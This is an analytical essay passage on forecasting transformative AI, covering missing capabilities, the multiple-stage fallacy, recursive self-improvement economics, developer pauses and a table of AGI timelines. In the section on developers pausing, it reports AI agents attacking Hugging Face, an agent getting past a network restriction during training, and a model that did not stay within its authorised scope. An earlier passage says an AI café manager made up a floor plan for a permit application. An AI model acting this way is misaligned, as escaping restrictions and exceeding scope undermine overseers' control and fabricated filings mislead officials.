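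Published lists of the missing parts also differ. A common candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience after training, which Narayanan and Kapoor called an open research problem in 2025. Wiblin's candidates include original insight and the ability to learn from few examples. He is also unsure how soon AI will handle messy work, where goals are vague and the results of a decision may take months to appear. In 2025 some people in the industry thought models had to become a hundred times more reliable before they could do significant jobs.

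| Candidate part | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continual learning | No visible progress by July, but agents became useful anyway |
| Memory within a long task | Better handling of context took one model from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Reliability over long tasks | Improving quickly in software, but models still never complete some tasks |
| Judgement in messy work | Businesses run by AI opened and served customers, but lost money |
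| Original insight | New results in mathematics, at least one of them through methodical search |

Continual learning shows how forecasting from such a list can go wrong. Many people thought agents would need it or some other major design change, but agents turned out to need neither. Either the list was wrong, or greater skill at each step made up for the missing part, as software can clean up the output of a poor camera sensor. Transformative AI is a much harder goal than a useful coding agent, so it might still require continual learning.

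Reliability is easier to measure. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. A company that wanted to do without staff would still need people for the tasks the model always fails.

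The best evidence on messy work comes from a few odd experiments. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager arranged electricity and broadband and supervised two baristas. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés also fail under human managers, so the losses alone don't show that the models did worse than people would have.

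In one business simulation, AI models start with $500 and run a vending machine. Their typical final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models do far better on well-defined office tasks. Graders preferred a professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were also AI models. Wiblin regrets that no test can show whether the gap between well-defined and messy work is closing.

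In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It listed possible approaches, worked through them one at a time and borrowed a technique from another branch of mathematics. In July Wiblin was surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, but that judgement is now out of date. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports a much larger set of results in October, some of which could contain errors. The number of results shows how productive such a model can be, but not whether it can see a problem in a new way, which is the kind of insight Wiblin was looking for.

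Kodak's list of parts was incomplete too, but a ninefold disagreement about how many pixels a camera needed moved Sasson's predicted date by only six years. Judgement can't be measured in a unit like the pixel, so nobody can calculate how far a similar disagreement about AI would move a forecast.

### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the probability of each of ten required steps, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplies these estimates to get an overall probability. It was written for a contest with a demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

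| Step by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
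| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The ten chances average about 64%, but multiplying them gives only 0.4%. The result is also very sensitive to the individual estimates. Halving each step's chance of failure would raise it to 12%.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

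Arbital suggests several reasons for such errors. When people imagine that the early stages have gone well, they raise the later odds less than they would if those stages really had. They also avoid extreme numbers, so listing more stages lowers the final estimate, and they overlook ways to reach the outcome without passing through every stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that forecasters should never use the method is too strong. The multiplication is correct if each probability fully accounts for the stages before it, and one unexpected outcome can't show that the method usually fails.

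*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about the opposite error, which can occur when a forecast lists many alternative routes to the same event. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If the forecaster is a little too generous and gives each 10%, the total rises to 65%.

A critic made a more specific objection in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper. The steps can make up for one another, since better algorithms need fewer chips and a very capable AI could manage with cruder robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives about 3% instead of the correct 50%.

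The paper's defence was that its probabilities were conditional and so already allowed for this, and that a war counted only if it delayed AGI past 2043. Conditional probabilities don't fully answer the critic, because the method still counts a failure at any step as a failure of the whole. Both sides agreed that they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself. The paper's estimate would have been higher under a looser definition of AGI, such as AI that more than doubled the world's output.

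The third step had the lowest chance, 16%, but running costs seem a smaller obstacle in 2026. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's. That is about $3 for work that takes a $100-an-hour programmer one hour. But the analysis covers only software tasks that models can complete, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant a system that could do nearly any job. Even if the third step were certain, their combined probability for all the steps would rise only to 2.5%.

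Chip production has grown quickly but has not kept up with demand. In mid-2026, the world's AI computing capacity was tripling each year, but the price of renting a 2022 chip had risen by half since December. Progress in software is weak evidence of how capable robots are. One of the paper's defenders argued in the forum discussion that if existing robots were good enough for most jobs, companies would already pay people $1 an hour to operate them remotely.

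### Parts with a common cause

The camera's sensor, batteries and printer improved for different customers, so a delay in one did not hold up the others. Many of AI's parts depend on the same computing power and investment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build even better ones. Wiblin put the combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2026 at an annual rate of 700%, but most of the money that AI developers spend still comes from investors.

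A common cause can make joint success far more likely than the product of the separate chances suggests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investment and research go very well, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise, each has a 40% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is nearly 13%, because the successes tend to occur together. To get this result by multiplying step by step, a forecaster would have to raise the chance of each step to account for the earlier successes, reaching 83% for the fifth. According to Arbital, people fail to make this adjustment.

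Parts with a common cause can also fail together. If investors withdrew, AI developers would have less money for chips, experiments and data at the same time. Wiblin expects another shared limit by about 2030, when AI will use so much of the world's chip and memory output that developers can no longer grow by taking supplies from phones and games. The memory shortage that raised the price of Meta's headsets may be an early sign.

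Some parts of transformative AI depend little on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Training can improve the narrow ones quickly because a computer can check much of the work, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how far those gains carry over to work that a computer can't check. Adding chips also doesn't bring about organisational changes, such as a hospital reorganising its wards. A forecaster could reasonably treat computing power, algorithms and coding skill as closely linked, but should estimate judgement and organisational change separately.

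### AI that works on AI

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, whereas Kodak's cameras did not design better sensors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

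Faster research does not follow automatically. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, although METR's uncertain October estimate was roughly a doubling. Wiblin describes a possible false alarm earlier in the year, when Claude Mythos Preview brought six months' progress in three months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress returned to the old rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin suspects the jump came from training an unusually large model.

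Anthropic also tested Mythos's research judgement. Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time when researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI models that knew how the work had turned out judged which direction was better. The results suggest that Mythos could catch some mistakes, but they are weak evidence that it could set the direction of research.

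Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model this happens when

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. The paper sets r at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The term c is the number of points added to the capabilities index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which the paper estimates at 6.5. The last term, e, is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. With these values of r and c, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

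Their rough estimate of e since the launch of coding agents is 9%, so they conclude that the feedback can't yet sustain acceleration by itself. In the earlier chain-reaction arithmetic, this corresponds to a k of about 0.6. Each improvement people make would lead to about two and a half in total, counting the first, and progress would still depend on adding people and chips.

This margin depends on uncertain estimates. If algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate the paper lists, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9%. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 23%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the calculation assumes. The 9% comes from engineers'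 reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge these uncertainties, think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing that process needs, the total would only halve and could fall no further. Experiments could limit progress in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. Wiblin thinks Anthropic could replace its entire staff with AI and find that progress only doubled in speed, or that it sped up 10 or 20 times, which is a much larger uncertainty than any in the camera's history.

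### Developers can decide to wait

Kodak held back digital products that might hurt film, but it couldn't stop Sony or Casio from releasing theirs. In 2026 AI developers held back for a different reason. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

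In September, after an agent got past a network restriction during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause in work with its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both are examples of the seventh step in the ten-step table, a delay that AI itself causes, but a few weeks or months matter little to a forecast for 2043.

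A pause by one company may barely delay transformative AI. Suppose three developers would reach some capability in January 2028, April 2028 and January 2029. A one-year pause by the first would delay the capability's arrival by three months, to April, while a one-year pause by all three would delay it by a year. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all want the ability to arrange a coordinated pause, and that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of development. Cunningham and colleagues write that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially even if research accelerated.

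When a company shelves a model, capability can also advance without any adoption. GPT-6.1 Astra existed in October but had no public users, so anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by its products would have underestimated it. Long pauses between releases could make the eventual change look more sudden, because several generations of improvement might reach the public at once.

### How far apart the forecasts are

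In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Part of its definition was intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this part and explains why its author is sceptical of the prediction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and AI capabilities then increase rapidly.

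The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that progress in coding was between 0.66 and 1.04 times the scenario's pace, depending on the version of the forecast. The lower figure compares progress with the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. At the lower pace, events that the scenario placed two years after April 2025 would take about three years and happen in 2028 instead of 2027.

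The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions on general AI, each of which requires one system to pass several tests.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
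|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Automated AI research leads to a surge in capability | 2027, in a scenario |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | AI can do all AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" system passes tests that include conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
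| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general system passes harder tests, which include assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

None of these events is the same as transformative AI. A system could pass Metaculus's easier tests without changing the economy much, and AI could transform the economy while remaining worse than people in a few occupations. Much of the spread in the forecasts therefore comes from their different definitions. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, and its experts gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100. Someone who accepted that figure, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, would put the overall chance of AGI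 by 2050 at 40%.

Some of the disagreement is real, and Wiblin traces it to four unknowns: which skills AI needs to improve itself, whether current methods can teach the missing ones, how far training on checkable tasks helps with other work, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. More coding tests would do little to resolve most of these. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that people were "flying blind", because there were no longer any strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI was not coming soon.

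Forecasters' moods have also changed faster than the technology. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of short timelines became popular in early 2025, lost favour later that year and returned in early 2026, while AI was "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful. Wiblin's own forecast moved by only about a year in the first half of 2026. Based on recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. All the forecasts in the table predate METR's November measurements, so some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

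### Using the cases in a forecast

The historical cases can improve how forecasters estimate when transformative AI will arrive, though they can't supply a date. The easiest place to start is a smaller outcome that people can check, such as whether, by the end of 2028, an AI model will be able to run a small shop at a profit for a year without a human manager.

The first task is to name the parts and decide in advance what would count as ready. Supporters of virtual reality have rarely done this. The shop might need reliability over months of routine work, sound business judgement, and a memory of what has worked before. The test for reliability could be a year of orders without missing a deadline that forces the shop to close. Each part should have a range of dates. The forecaster might give judgement a 10% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end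 of 2032. Reliability might have a 70% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, and memory 60%.

If the three parts are independent, the chance that all are ready by then is 21%. If they depend entirely on the same progress, it is 50%, the chance of the least likely part. The forecaster has to choose a figure in that range and justify it. Better training would probably help with all three, so 35% might be reasonable.

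The list of parts may also be wrong. If the shop could manage without a special kind of memory, as coding agents managed without continual learning, even the independent estimate would rise to 35%. A required part that nobody has thought of would lower the estimate. A sudden breakthrough could make the list irrelevant, but clear jumps equal to a century of progress have been rare, at about 1% per trend per decade, so this possibility should add little to the estimate without specific evidence.

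Adoption needs a separate forecast, because an AI that can run a shop still has to be legal and cheap enough, and owners have to want it. Video calling wasn't widely adopted until about ten years after its parts were ready, while digital cameras took about five years to go from 3% of sales to half. A forecaster might therefore allow two to fifteen years between the first profitable AI-run shop and the point when AI runs a tenth of small shops. An AI company could start using a new model in its own research within a few days.

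New evidence should change only the estimates it bears on. If Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco began to make money, the forecaster should raise the estimated chance that AI will acquire business judgement, but keep the adoption forecast much the same until other shop owners start to copy the shop.
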